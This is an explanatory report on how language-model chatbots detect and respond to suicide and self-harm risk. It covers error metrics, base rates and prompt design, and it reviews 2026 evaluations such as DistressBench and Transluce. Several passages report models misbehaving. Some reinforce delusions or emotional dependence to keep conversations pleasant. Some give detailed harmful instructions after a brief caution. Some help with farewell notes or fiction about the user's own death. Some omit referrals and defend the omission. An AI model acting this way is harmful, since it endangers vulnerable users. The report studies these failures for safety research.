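# Improving crisis detection in language models through prompts, fine-tuning, clinical feedback and repeated testing

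## What crisis detection is and how its errors are counted

Crisis detection is the task of deciding, from what a person writes, whether they may be at risk of serious harm and need help. Software now needs to do this because people confide in chatbots. These run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure as roughly 1.2 million people a week.

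A detector is a model, or a prompt given to a model, that labels a message or conversation for risk. It can miss a person in danger or flag someone who is not. A detector that flags more readily usually misses fewer people but raises more false alarms, so no single number describes how good it is.

Most of the research is on suicide and self-harm, though clinicians use "crisis" more broadly. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test set built with psychologists and social workers, also covers domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risky behaviour.

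### Noticing, replying and connecting

To serve a person in crisis well, a chatbot must detect the risk, reply in a way that steadies the person, and connect them to human help such as a helpline, a clinician or a friend. Studies often combine these three tasks into one score, so readers can't tell which one failed.

Bentley and colleagues tested the rubric from VERA-MH, an open-source safety test in which one language model plays a distressed user and another grades the chatbot's side of the conversation. The grader separately rates whether the chatbot detects potential risk, confirms it with a direct question where needed, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of an AI. Confirmation deserves its own rating because a chatbot, unlike a program that sorts old posts, can ask the user about the risk.

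*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can recognise a crisis without taking every step needed to connect the user to help. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and revised a checklist for each, and the team scored 25 models against the checklists. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action the clinicians had specified for getting the user to help. Most of those replies still offered some route to a human being, but in 18% of these conversations the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% no reply did. The median model satisfied 82.5% of the weighted criteria for identifying the crisis and 85.2% for compassion, but 70.3% for resources and only 46.0% for de-escalation, and better detection alone would not fix those last two shortfalls.

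Identification is hard to score when a chatbot produces only a reply, because a grader has to infer from the reply whether the model detected distress. The clinicians in DistressBench agreed with one another on identification 75.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven dimensions, because nobody had settled whether a reply must name the distress or can show recognition implicitly. If a detector outputs an explicit label, researchers can count its errors directly.

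### Where detection happens in a chatbot

The chat model can detect a crisis itself, without a separate component. Its training shapes how it responds to signs of danger in the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this kind of training for risk that builds up gradually, where earlier signs of distress change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary by itself. OpenAI also added "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation into a later one for a limited time.

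A developer can also run a classifier, an often small model that sorts text into categories, alongside the chat model. Anthropic runs one on conversations with its chatbot Claude. When the classifier detects that a user may need support, a banner appears with helplines and other services.

A router uses detection to decide which model answers. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model spends longer working through the context before it answers.

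Products combine these arrangements. Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, pairs a chat model trained to handle risk with an independent classifier. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Slingshot employees, audited 20,000 real conversations and confirmed 80 with suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had missed. In 77 of the 80, the chat model had supplied crisis resources anyway. A published miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers a single component or the whole product.

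How much text the detector reads also matters. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how urgent the urge was. The classifier did not trigger on later messages that used only the code and contained nothing to detect when read individually.

### How clinicians grade risk

Clinicians distinguish several levels of suicidal thinking, which they call ideation, rather than sorting people into "suicidal" and "not suicidal". Passive ideation is a wish to be dead or not to wake up, and active ideation is thinking about ending one's own life. If the ideation is active, clinicians ask whether the person has thought of a method, has some intention of acting and has worked out a plan.

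The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale puts these distinctions in order. A study of a Nairobi cohort, *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, lists its five levels of ideation:

1. a wish to be dead
2. non-specific active suicidal thoughts
3. suicidal thoughts with a method
4. suicidal intent
5. suicidal intent with a plan

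The scale also covers how frequent, lasting and controllable the thoughts are, what the person has done (preparations, interrupted attempts, actual attempts) and how dangerous any attempt was. The Korean validation study *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms* classes an ideation score of 4 or more as high risk. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds for action, based on the answers and on factors such as how recent the thoughts or behaviour are.

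A yes-or-no label leaves out nearly all of this. Suppose a test contains 100 crisis messages, 80 expressing passive ideation and 20 expressing intent with a plan. One detector misses ten of the passive messages, and another misses ten of those with a plan. Both catch 90 of the 100 messages and get the same score, but few clinicians would consider them equally good. The label is also no help in deciding what to do next, since a wish not to wake up and a plan for tonight are both marked "yes".

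Finer labels also lead to disagreement about where to draw the line between them. Byun and colleagues count Columbia levels 1 to 3 as "passive" ideation and levels 4 and 5 as "active", although level 2 is already active on the scale itself. Their written definition of active ideation also includes any mention of a method, which is level 3. A person who has thought of a method but does not intend to use it is therefore active by the written definition but passive by the level numbers. Results on "passive ideation" from two studies can cover different groups of people.

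Labels also depend on when a crisis happened and to whom. In CRADLE Bench, Byun and colleagues mark each crisis as ongoing or past, because a current danger calls for a faster response than something that happened years ago. They label only what happened to the writer, so a post about a friend's abuse does not count as a crisis. Anthropic's protocol for its banner also covers users who want to help somebody else and fiction centred on suicide. Flagging a message from someone trying to help a suicidal friend would therefore be an error in CRADLE Bench but correct on Claude.ai.

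### The four measures

Once researchers have fixed a definition and obtained human labels, every message falls into one of four groups.

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Detector leaves it | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true crises that the detector flags:

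$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Specificity is the share of non-crises that it leaves unflagged:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be true crises:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

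F1 weighs a missed crisis and a false alarm equally, but the VERA-MH rubric rates a failure to recognise or respond to risk as having "high potential for harm" and a flag where no risk exists as suboptimal but unlikely to hurt anyone. Ranking detectors by F1 therefore assumes that the two errors are equally serious, and studies that do this usually don't justify the assumption.

All four measures also treat the human label as correct, but it can be wrong. In CRADLE Bench, the labels on 131 of the 600 test posts differed from the output of GPT and Claude models, and Byun and colleagues sent those posts back to a psychologist for a second decision.

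### Why most alarms are false when crises are rare

Sensitivity looks only at crises and specificity only at non-crises, so neither depends on how common crises are. Precision does. If $p$ is the share of messages that are crises, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, or 500 in every million. A detector with 94% sensitivity and 99% specificity would look excellent in most papers. In a million messages, it would catch 470 of the 500, miss 30, and wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,500, or 9,995. Only 470 of its 10,465 flags would be correct, so its precision would be about 4.5%, with about 21 false alarms for every correct flag.

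Nothing about the detector has to change for these numbers to look completely different. Only the mix of messages does:

| Share of crises | Caught per million | False alarms per million | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 9,400 | 9,900 | 48.7% | 0.64 |
| 0.05% | 470 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 0.09 |

Published test sets are near the top of this table. In CRADLE Bench, 414 of the 600 test posts contain a crisis. A developer can learn very little about performance on live traffic from precision and F1 on such a set. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better to live traffic, but only if the live messages resemble the test messages. A non-crisis post from a depression forum is much harder to classify correctly than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so specificity may well be higher on everyday traffic than on the benchmark.

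Specificity would have to reach about 99.95% for half of the flags in the worked example to be correct. A small test cannot show whether a detector is that good. On the 186 non-crisis posts in CRADLE Bench, a detector with 99% specificity would raise about two false alarms and one with 99.95% would most likely raise none, but chance alone could produce that difference.

Ash provides a real case from the middle of the table. Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random, and clinicians who had not seen the automated results found suicidal or self-harm content in six of them, or 1%. A language model that the team used to audit past conversations had flagged all six and five others. Its specificity was 99.2% (589 of 594), close to that of the detector in the example, and its precision was 54.5% (6 of 11), close to what the formula gives for a rate of 1%. Its sensitivity of 100% is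 much less certain, because with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The model could therefore miss nearly half of such conversations.

Measuring sensitivity in live use takes a lot of reading because crises are rare and somebody has to read messages that the detector did not flag. If 0.05% of messages involve a crisis, a reader would have to go through about 200,000 random messages to find 100 crises. Checking only the flagged messages takes far less work, but it measures only precision. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychologically risky chatbot replies, checked only what its detectors flagged and reports that it therefore cannot estimate sensitivity or how common the problem is.

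The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's own figures, which come from an initial analysis and which the company warns may change materially. The figure of 0.15% of weekly users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and ideation. OpenAI also estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the detector in the example would have a precision below 1%.

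Error rates also change when they are counted by conversation instead of by message. A person in crisis usually writes more than one message, so a detector that misses one may catch the next. Each message is also another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one flag.

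### What a flag should set off

A precision of 4.5% may be acceptable or useless, depending on what happens after a message is flagged. A banner with a helpline number takes a moment's attention from a user who did not need it. Showing about 10,000 unnecessary banners in a million messages is arguably justified if it reaches 470 people, and this is why Anthropic can define the trigger for its banner so broadly.

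False alarms do more harm when they change the chatbot's reply. A novelist may get a safety check instead of an answer, and a grieving person may have to say again that they are not in danger. The VERA-MH rubric marks chatbots down for repeated or unnecessary safety questions. Many false alarms are still tolerable if the change is mild, such as one direct question asked kindly, because the person's answer provides evidence that the original message lacked. Refusing to continue because of the same flag would be much harder to justify.

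If reviewers spent three minutes on each flag, the detector in the example would create more than 500 hours of reading per million messages, nearly all of it spent on people who are not in crisis and did not expect a stranger to read their conversation. A system that uses human reviewers therefore needs a stricter trigger, or an automatic check before the human one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a system for an optional feature that alerts a friend or relative the user has chosen. Automated monitoring looks for signs of a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained reviewers examine the case before any message is sent, aiming to finish within an hour. Human review of every notification is reasonable here because a false alarm would disclose something private to somebody the user knows. However, the reviewers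 can only remove false alarms, because they never see the people the automated system missed.

One product can thus need several thresholds, and developers can derive each from the relative cost of the two errors.

### The means of reducing errors

Moving a threshold only trades misses for false alarms. To reduce both, developers have to improve the detector or the system around it. The easiest change is to rewrite the prompt, including the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a deployed model receives before the user's first message. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on labelled examples, which changes its weights. If real conversations are too scarce or too private to use, developers can train on synthetic ones written by a language model. Curriculum training presents the examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Mental health professionals can supply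 labels, rankings or example answers, and reinforcement learning can then train the model to favour the behaviour they rate highly. Guardrails, which are components outside the chat model, can check messages or replies and intervene. Finally, developers can test a system, fix the failures they find and test it again, keeping some examples out of all training and prompt tuning so that the final score is fair.

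## What current chatbots still miss

A safety gap is a measurable type of case in which a system either fails to detect risk or detects it but does not act on it. A better detector may help with the first failure, but it will change very little when the model detected the danger and then wrote a poor reply.

Four evaluations from 2026 show which gaps remain. In *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent five models single messages from public mental health datasets. mpathic, a clinician-founded company that works with the large AI developers, launched the benchmark mPACT in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026). Its suicide test consists of role plays by 50 licensed clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how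 AI systems behave, simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Rein and colleagues at Scale AI built the most recent evaluation, DistressBench.

| Study | The user's side | Models | What the graders scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| mpathic, May | 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns | Leading chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Safety and helpfulness |
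| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, June | 2,044 single messages from 12 datasets | 5, the oldest from July 2024 | Appropriateness, from 1 to 5 |
| Transluce, August | 157 simulated users in over 50,000 conversations | 77 variants, from May 2024 to July 2026 | 14 behaviours |
| Rein and colleagues, October | 718 conversations with one to five user messages | 25 | Clinicians' checklists |

All four studies predate the newest models on sale at the end of 2026. Automated judges did the grading in at least three, and a later section discusses how far to trust such judges and simulated users.

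### Open disclosures: mostly a solved problem

Recent models rarely respond badly to someone who says plainly that they are suicidal. Transluce found almost no instances in which these models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

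Transluce ran this comparison through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), as most outside evaluators do. The older models might have behaved differently in the consumer apps of their day, where the developer adds its own instructions and safeguards. For current models, the difference seems small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs, and apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer.

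The study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues examines five slightly older models in more detail. The team drew messages at random from about 239,600 and used gpt-4o-mini to sort them into "no crisis" or one of six kinds of crisis: self-harm, thoughts of suicide, thoughts of violence, acute anxiety, drug or alcohol problems, and dangerous risk-taking. Each model answered every message three times, with no added instructions and no earlier conversation. gpt-4o-mini then scored each reply three times, following a protocol that psychologists helped write. A reply counted as harmful if its average score was 1, the lowest possible.

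| Model | Harmful replies to all messages | Harmful replies to self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column makes every model look safer than it was, because 1,231 of the 2,044 messages contained no crisis. The second column is more informative, as it is based on 139 messages and 417 replies per model. The rarest categories have too few replies to compare models with much confidence. For example, grok-4-fast's harmful rate of 14.04% on risk-taking is 8 of 57 replies.

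Even a model that rarely gives harmful replies can give useless ones. gpt-4o-mini often responded to disclosures of suicidal thoughts with an apology, a statement that it could not help and a suggestion to see a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal ideation scored in the middle band of the scale, mostly for this reason. gpt-5-nano, released 13 months later, usually gave concrete crisis resources and simple grounding techniques instead.

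Newer models are not always safer. Although grok-4-fast came out a month after gpt-5-nano, it did far worse, so the developer's training choices seem to matter more than the release date. Developers have since replaced most of these models. Four months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's main entries in DistressBench were versions of GPT-5.6. The table's exact rates are therefore mainly of historical interest, but later studies find some of the same weaknesses in newer models.

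### The gaps that remain

| Gap | What happens | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect wording | The user hints at risk or asks a factual question, and the reply treats it as ordinary | Mostly detection |
| Risk that builds over turns | No single message is alarming, but the conversation is | Detection and action |
| Risk hidden in a task request | The user asks for help with writing or practical preparations that concern their own death | Detection and action |
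| Recognition without referral | The reply shows that the model registered the crisis but omits steps towards help | Action |
| False alarms on harmless talk | The system treats a safe user as a user in danger | Detection, in the opposite direction |

### Indirect wording

People in acute distress often ask for information instead of describing how they feel. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models had difficulty with these requests. When a message asked about methods or dangers without stating a reason, the models were more likely to give a neutral, technically accurate answer, with little or no attempt to find out whether the person was at risk.

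The same study contains evidence that a chatbot's reply can miss a risk that the underlying model is able to detect. The study used gpt-4o-mini both to label messages and to reply to them as a chatbot. For labelling, the prompt defined each category, gave examples and told the model to choose one. For replying, the model received only the message. It labelled one question about self-injury as self-harm, but answered the same question with a list of factual explanations and some advice about treating injuries. In cases like this, where the model can recognise the risk when instructed to classify the message, a developer may not need to teach it anything new, and the prompt is the obvious place to start.

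Other cases are harder because the message is ambiguous. One message that gpt-4o-mini labelled as violent thoughts was a short question about causing a minor physical symptom in somebody else, which could equally have come from a curious reader. Human experts disagree about such messages too. Four of them labelled 206 messages, and their average pairwise agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. gpt-4o-mini agreed with the experts slightly more (0.65) than they agreed with one another. No detector can be expected to get all of these right from one message, but a chatbot can ask why the user wants to know, and the models in this study rarely did.

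Newer models still have trouble with hints, at least on some subjects. Axios reports that in mpathic's tests, the chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness in the suicide role plays, and mpathic singled out GPT-5.2 for consistently avoiding harmful responses. All of the models did less well on eating disorders, which users might present as dieting, discipline, fitness or a health project. This indirect wording is difficult because the user may be proud of the behaviour and see nothing to disclose.

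Models differ widely in how well they recognize distress. In DistressBench, the best of the 25 models met 93.3% of the weighted criteria for identifying distress, while Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2%, which suggests that it often missed the crisis entirely. Rein and colleagues included 165 conversations in which the user only implies distress. Clinicians agreed somewhat more often when grading identification in these conversations than in the explicit ones (79.3% against 74.0%), so subtle wording does not explain why they found identification hard to grade.

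### Risk that builds over turns

A conversation can become dangerous even when a detector would not flag any single message in it. The Ash user's private code of shapes and colours was an extreme case. More often, a person mentions a loss, then sleeplessness, then a wish to put their affairs in order.

Some evidence suggests that models handle longer conversations badly, but it is weaker than it first appears. In DistressBench, models satisfied 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-turn conversations and 68.5% in multi-turn ones, nearly all of which had exactly three user messages. Rein and colleagues do not attribute the difference to decline over the conversation. The longer conversations may be harder, or their checklists may demand more. The team also scores only the final reply, and the conversation leading up to it includes the model's own earlier replies. They tried to measure decline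 directly by having clinicians rate each reply for safety, but the clinicians' ratings agreed barely better than chance (a kappa of about 0.03), and the team withdrew the measure.

Three user messages are also too few to show much of how risk builds up. SIM-VAIL, an auditing system from researchers at University College London, Oxford, Microsoft AI and elsewhere, ran 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Each of the 30 simulated users combined a vulnerability, such as depression or mania, with an intention for the conversation. Risk in the chatbots' replies accumulated over several turns rather than appearing suddenly, and concerning behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania. Newer chatbots did better.

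Much longer conversations can go wrong even when the user's condition is visible. Alongside the main benchmark, Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges in which testers deliberately tried to draw Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite into unsafe behaviour. They succeeded in 18. The most common problem, in 15 conversations, was that the model went along with the user to keep the conversation pleasant. It encouraged emotional dependence in ten conversations and reinforced psychotic beliefs in ten. Because the test covered one small model and the testers were trying to make it fail, these figures are not a failure rate for ordinary users. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when each one went wrong.

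The gap therefore includes both missing the evidence of a crisis and failing to act on it. A detector that reads only the latest message misses what earlier messages established, which more context could correct. A model that has agreed with someone for 30 exchanges may have enough evidence of a crisis and still keep agreeing, so the developer has to change the model's behaviour. None of these tests separates the two failures turn by turn, although CRADLE-Dialogue, covered in the section on synthetic conversations, does count detection errors at individual turns.

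### Risk hidden in a task request

Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats a user's situation as just another task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that the story might be about the user. In the few remaining cases where models gave practical help with preparing for death, they also tended to treat the request as a task, such as writing farewell notes to loved ones.

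Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, describes this mainly as a failure to notice. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," she says in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. But the same article reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and also supply the writing or practical help the user wanted. A model that adds a helpline number has presumably detected some risk, so a more sensitive detector would not have stopped it from finishing the task.

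Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues saw a cruder version of this in grok-4-fast and llama-4-scout, whose harmful replies typically opened with a short caution and then gave detailed instructions. A grader who checks only for a warning or a helpline would pass many of these replies. They are still an improvement on the replies of older systems, which more often gave the harmful content without expressing concern, but the caution and the instructions need separate scores.

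This gap is difficult to close because the requests are often legitimate. Novelists write about suicide, bereaved people write about those they have lost, and people with terminal illnesses write farewell letters. Clinicians understand well how half of Transluce's 14 behaviours affect people in crisis, but creative writing about suicide is a grey area that the team identified only during the evaluation. Refusing every such request would reduce the number of missed crises but cause many false alarms.

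Useful evidence of a crisis is usually in the details around the request. During the research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. When a story about the user's own death includes a real friend, the chatbot has a reason to stop and ask, even though a request for fiction is unremarkable by itself.

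### Recognition without referral

Nix (2026) described the best-known result of 2026 in TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, writing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The result is easy to misread, because DistressBench's 35.3% counts every conversation in which a chatbot recognised distress but missed a resource action, not just those without any referral.

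Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these conversations to find out what was missing. In 77.0%, the model had named a crisis line or emergency service at some point, and in 8.0% it had offered nothing adequate to the risk the user had expressed. Most replies were incomplete or generic, for example suggesting "a professional" where the clinicians wanted a particular service or a specific safety step. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply, which the scoring rule counts as a failure. That rule is debatable, since the user has already seen the earlier reply.

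Every model still missed a resource action in some of the conversations it recognised, from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. Clinicians' labels on a smaller set gave almost the same overall rate as the automated judges (38.0% against 38.6%). Short replies alone do not explain the omissions, since the rate was 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest. Models did not do noticeably better when the danger was more urgent. Their average scores ranged only from 70.0% for users who were planning to harm themselves to 71.9% for those already acting.

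Both recognition and action still need work. Models missed a resource action in 12,824 (35.3%) of the 36,337 attempts in which they met every recognition criterion. But with 25 models, three runs each and 713 eligible conversations, there were about 53,500 attempts, so models missed at least one recognition criterion in roughly 17,000, which is more than the 12,824. Many of those 17,000 are probably partial misses, or replies that showed recognition without stating it, but they are too many to ignore.

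A follow-up experiment suggests that the omissions persist mainly because models do not prefer replies that include the missing items. For criteria that a model had failed, the team showed it its own reply and a clinician's reference reply that met the criterion, without saying which was which. They asked which was the better message to send and, in a second condition that also showed the criterion, which reply satisfied it. In cases that accounted for 85.0% of the lost marks, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but did not choose it as the better message. Cases in which it could not tell the two apart accounted for only 4.1%. When the missing item was a resource action, the models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their written justifications.

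So most models can apply the clinicians' standard but do not use it by default. But part of the effect came from the style of the reference replies, because models chose the alternative 34.0% of the time when another model had written it, against 10.4% when it was the clinicians' reference. Choosing between two finished replies also does not show why the model wrote its original reply as it did. When the researchers gave models their own account of what was missing and asked for a new reply, it met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. Still, the result is encouraging for methods that tell a model what clinicians want or train it to provide that, and it gives little reason to expect a more sensitive detector to help.

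The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria overall, against a median of 71.4%. The highest score on de-escalation was 74.6%, also far above the median. A deployed model can therefore do much better than most do. Muse Spark 1.2 also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words against 320 across all the models, and it fell from first place to seventh when the team adjusted for length. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since a safety plan takes words, but a person in crisis may not read such a long reply.

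### False alarms on harmless talk

None of the four studies was designed to count how often a chatbot treats a safe user as one in danger. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues come closest, because most of their messages contained no crisis. Replies to these messages from gpt-4o-mini and llama-4-scout both averaged 4.96 out of 5, which suggests that badly misplaced crisis replies were uncommon, though an average rating doesn't show how many false alarms occurred. The border between anxiety and no crisis was the hardest to label. When one expert called a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. A detector will produce "false alarms" on such messages whichever expert's label the researchers adopt.

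DistressBench contains only distressed users, so it cannot measure false alarms on harmless talk, but Rein and colleagues found a safeguard that reacted to the wrong signal. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The pattern suggested a content filter, either the provider's or that of the gateway through which the team reached the model. Replies were empty in 34.2% of attempts on conversations where the user's agitation was escalating and 15.3% where the user was angry, but only 0.8% on those about suicidal thoughts or suicide planning. The team concludes that the filter responded more to surface hostility than to danger.

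However, when the team grouped the same conversations by stage instead of by subject, the filter blanked replies most often where users were planning something (17.8%) and much less often where they were only having thoughts of harm (2.4%), although the conversations classed as suicide planning did not show this increase. The 7.5% figure is also an upper bound, because one blank reply made later blanks in the same conversation more likely, and users of the consumer app may never encounter this filter.

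Fable 5.1 returned blank replies in only 1.7% of attempts, which raised its overall score to 71.6%, compared with 69.4% for its predecessor. But on the conversations that both versions answered, the newer one scored slightly lower (72.6% against 74.9%). The apparent improvement in crisis support came from the filter blocking fewer replies, so comparing two versions of a product requires testing the filter and the model separately.

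Evidence on harmless talk is scarce because of what researchers choose to test. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most mental health evaluations have focused on emergencies. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop its own benchmark, which also covers conversations about everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting somebody else, where a needless safety check would be most out of place. Until such tests report false alarms separately, a developer could close several of the other gaps by making a chatbot treat every user as at risk, and crisis benchmarks would show only the improvement.

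## Changing the prompt

A prompt changes what a model does without changing its weights. This is how gpt-4o-mini could label a question as self-harm and still answer it as an ordinary request for facts. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon at almost no cost, and can restore the old wording if the new wording does worse. The prompt can define what counts as risk, set the scale, give worked examples, ask for reasoning before the answer and specify the answer's format. It also determines whether the model receives any of the earlier conversation, and in what form.

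### Building a detection prompt

Suppose a developer wants to sort messages by suicide risk. The prompt might grow in four stages, with general descriptions standing in for the example messages here:

| Stage | Text added | Errors it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Is this person at risk of suicide? Answer yes or no." | None yet |
| Clinical definitions | "Rate the writer's own current risk. 0: no suicidal thoughts, even if very distressed. 1: a wish to be dead or not to wake up. 2: thoughts of ending their life, without intent. 3: intent or a plan. U: possible signs of risk that call for a question." | False alarms on sadness, past crises and worries about a friend; missed passive ideation |
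| Worked examples | "[A joke that exaggerates annoyance about homework]: 0. [A goodbye from someone giving away belongings, with no mention of death]: U." | False alarms on figures of speech; missed hints |
| Required evidence | "Before the rating, copy the words that support it. Check for intent or a plan separately." | Flags with no basis in the text; overlooked plans |

With only the bare question, a model has to use its own definition, and two models may use different ones. Including definitions in the prompt gives them the same ones to work from. The "U" label lets the chatbot respond to an ambiguous message by asking for clarification. Examples help with distinctions that are hard to define in general terms, such as the difference between a joke and a disclosure.

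The prompt asks for evidence before the rating because a model writes its answer in order, and evidence written after the rating could only justify it. A simple program can check that the words the model copied as evidence occur in the message. Even so, a model's verdict can be inconsistent with its answers about the underlying facts, as the section on detectors, verifiers and rules describes.

Each addition can also cause new errors. A model that must quote its evidence may miss someone whose risk shows only in a private code or in a pattern across several messages. Developers therefore have to test every stage on both crisis messages and harmless ones.

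### A better detector or a more eager one

If a new instruction makes a detector catch more crises, the detector may have become better at telling crises from other messages, or it may simply flag more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals of harmful requests. They calculated

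$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

where $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $FA$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily.

One study tested 13 models on the same requests under eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. Changing the prompt mostly changed $c$, the models' willingness to refuse. On an effect-size scale from 0 to 1 (partial eta squared), the type of prompt had an effect of 0.286 on willingness to refuse but only 0.080 on discrimination, while the choice of model had an effect of 0.914 on discrimination. Clearer instructions made models refuse more but didn't reliably improve their discrimination.

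The average $c$ was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing. At a $d'$ of 2.4, typical of the averages in the study, that shift would raise correct refusals from 74% to 82% and false refusals from 4.0% to 6.7%. A comparable shift in a crisis detector would add far more false alarms than correct flags in ordinary traffic, where crises are rare.

Refusing harmful requests is a different task from detecting crises, and the study tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each. A definition of crisis that excludes grief or jokes might help a model distinguish crises from other messages more than a general instruction to be careful. But an experiment that reports only how many crises the model caught cannot show whether the prompt improved that distinction or just made the model flag more messages.

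### Worked examples

The evidence that examples help is mixed. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) used sentences that Korean psychiatric patients had completed about themselves, their families and other topics. The team also had scores from a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts for 882 patients, and counted 15 or more out of 38 as high risk. Each model answered 1 for high risk or 0 for lower risk, first with no examples and then with four, two from each group.

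The team reported AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen high-risk patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lower-risk one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the sentences about the self, which worked best:

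| Model | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.723 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.635 | 0.704 |

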